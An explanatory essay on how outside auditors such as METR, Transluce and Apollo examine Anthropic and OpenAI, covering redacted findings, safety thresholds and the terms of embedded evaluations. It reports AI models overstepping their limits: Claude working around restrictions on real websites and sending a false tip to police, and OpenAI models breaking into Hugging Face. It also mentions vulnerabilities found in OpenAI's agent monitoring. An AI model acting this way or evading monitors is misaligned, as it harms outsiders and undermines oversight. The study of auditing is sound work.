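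METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. Such a revision would be easy to attribute to the audit because the new text would answer specific criticisms. It would improve the argument that the model is safe without making the model safer.

The May review also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the work itself. The August report addressed this, and its public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

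In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement of "not yet" 2 was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to 2. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

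### What METR saw and what it could print

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and saw computing and staffing data and test scores for unreleased models, but didn't ask to try those models themselves.

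METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of doing the calculation gave 1.1 to 2.9. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

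Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

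Keeping this secret is reasonable, especially for a company worried about a race, but it leaves the public unable to judge whether 2 is a better estimate than 1.4, the figure METR got when it included models from all developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether the report's findings depended on the missing material. It used that right to publish a table of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

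METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and making models more capable, which would have been particularly useful for measuring safety spending. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic's own estimate of 6 percent for safety therefore remains unaudited. The estimate may still be right, but the cancellation shows that Anthropic could decide which questions the auditor answered.

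### Five days between the assessment and the threshold

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had written that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. This sequence does not establish that METR pushed the company into making the disclosure.

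Anthropic gave a different reason. It said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The framework allows either kind of evidence, so Anthropic could accept that the threshold applied without accepting that its August report had been wrong about the models it already had.

The dates are also consistent with other causes. Anthropic first warned about the threshold before METR published anything, and Rijo had reported that warning by 3 November. Anthropic had probably seen METR's findings by then, since it had to decide what to redact, so METR may still have influenced the warning. But Anthropic's staff had access to the same data, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to tell investors about a limit it is about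 to reach.

METR's assessment probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep describing the threshold as a future one, but that is a smaller effect than causing the announcement. There is even less reason to credit METR with the six-week delay to training. Amodei didn't attribute the delay to the assessment, and the concerns about pace he had already raised in September could equally explain it.

### A costly change without an auditor

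Anthropic had made a more concrete change a month earlier, after an internal investigation. On 9 October, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it apparently did little damage. The police were angrier that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay they called "unacceptable".

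Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders from the tests. The suspension has drawbacks that a budget may not show. Engineers who want to test how a model uses the web now have to build imitation websites, which takes time. The tests could also be less informative, because a model that recognises an imitation may behave better than it would on the real internet.

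The change closely matches the problem, and Anthropic itself connected the two. No outside audit led to it. METR's staff were working at the company when it suspended access, but they were studying the pace of research, so a study that simply counted changes made during audits would have wrongly attributed this one to METR.

Outside pressure may still have contributed. After disclosing its own models' breakouts in the summer, Anthropic had good reason to look for similar incidents and to expect criticism if someone else found them first. The episode also shows that an auditor isn't always best placed to find a fault. The company had the logs, and an outsider with a narrow assignment might never have looked for a message to the Philadelphia police.

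### Holes in OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the version in use, but METR has not verified this.

When outside testers find a particular security flaw and the company fixes it, the testers deserve most of the credit, even if the company was already improving its security. OpenAI had a strong reason to improve its security, because its models broke into Hugging Face that same month. The break-in could explain why OpenAI fixed the flaws quickly, but its engineers still had to know where the flaws were.

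Repeating the same attacks would test whether the monitoring now works. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring, according to the company announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That assessment could start with the old vulnerabilities, much as Raji and Buolamwini tested again with the first set of faces.

### Two versions of an embedded evaluator

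In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team of six with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

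OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November, each with a separate assignment. One is the non-profit Transluce, which published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares Transluce's arrangement with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Promised as ongoing | Six weeks from early December |
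| Access | "Employee-like", including internal tools | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and documents |
| Scope | Risk assessments of the company's models and practices | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, and the public report can't include results on internal-only models |
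| Payment | None | None, but OpenAI covers computing |

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious limitation, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Transluce could find a similar danger in an unreleased model and be unable to tell the public.

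Apollo Research, another of the four, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

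Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't report what the engineer said. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but makes it much easier for the company to contain an employee's warning.

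Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

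OpenAI presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which gives companies until 31 December to hire an external auditor. Mowshowitz considers that plausible, but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's own promise. The accord asks for much less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz also thinks that the work of the fourth assessor, Goodfire, looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

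OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit before engineers fix it. Delaying publication until after a product launch would be much harder to defend, because customers and officials would learn of the flaw too late to affect the release.

### Terms that make a finding hard to ignore

Anthropic gives its main evaluator more access than OpenAI gives Transluce, but who receives Transluce's findings could matter more. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to it. A serious finding about an unreleased model would reach people with authority over the company, even if the public couldn't read it. The committee doesn't have to act or publish a reply, so the arrangement works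 only if its members are prepared to overrule executives.

The auditor's right to report what it was not shown also helps. Transluce will list the access it requested and say which requests OpenAI declined. If OpenAI withholds the results of a particular safety test, journalists and legislators can ask about that test by name, which they could not do if the company were able to keep its refusals secret.

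None of these terms helps much if the auditor is afraid of losing access. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges wrote this in September. METR has since published a conclusion that embarrassed its host, so the ties evidently didn't silence it, but the cancelled computing check supports the point about authority. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

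METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of the assessment team, who declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked the person's work. An auditor who might want to work for the company later still has a reason to soften criticism of it. Working without a fee removes only one of the pressures that Gujarat's lottery for pollution auditors was designed to reduce.

Staff numbers also limit what audits can cover. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, spent on one of the world's largest AI developers. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems in industries such as aviation, finance and nuclear power, and estimate that public bodies in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. That figure is rough, but it suggests that current assessments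 can examine only a few questions at each company.

### Deciding what happens before the auditor arrives

Many audits change very little. *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) examined audits by regulators, journalists, academics, law firms and consultants, and found that only some led to the accountability their creators wanted. Whether an audit does so depends partly on the quality of the test, but also on whether an institution is ready to act on its results.

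Stein and colleagues recommend that AI developers commit in advance to particular actions for particular audit results, and that regulators connect audits to enforcement. Their advice is based on case studies that describe how auditing systems work but don't measure which are most effective, so it is untested. Still, the argument over Anthropic's threshold shows why it could help.

Suppose Anthropic had promised in August to wait 30 days before training its next model if METR estimated that research was moving at least 1.8 times as fast as before. METR's estimate of about 2 would have triggered the wait in November, without any argument over whether 1.97 counted as less than 2. Anthropic would then have had to wait or publicly break its promise.

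A numerical trigger could also cause a company an expensive delay just because the auditor chose one reasonable method over another. METR's alternative calculations ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The company would then have a strong reason to dispute the method or withhold data that might raise the estimate. The parties would have to agree on the calculation beforehand and let the auditor use its judgement when the data were incomplete.

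For faults that engineers can repair, a simpler commitment may be enough. The Government Accountability Office can't force federal agencies to adopt its recommendations, but in recent years they have implemented roughly three quarters of them within four years. The office keeps a public record of each recommendation and checks what the agency has done before marking the recommendation closed. Congress, which controls the agencies' budgets, can read the same record.

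That rate probably overstates the audits' effect, since some recommendations are easy and agencies would have carried out others anyway. An AI company also has no equivalent of Congress approving its budget. But an evaluator could keep the same kind of list for a developer, with a named executive responsible for each repair and a retest before anyone marks it finished. METR could start with the vulnerabilities that OpenAI says it has already patched.
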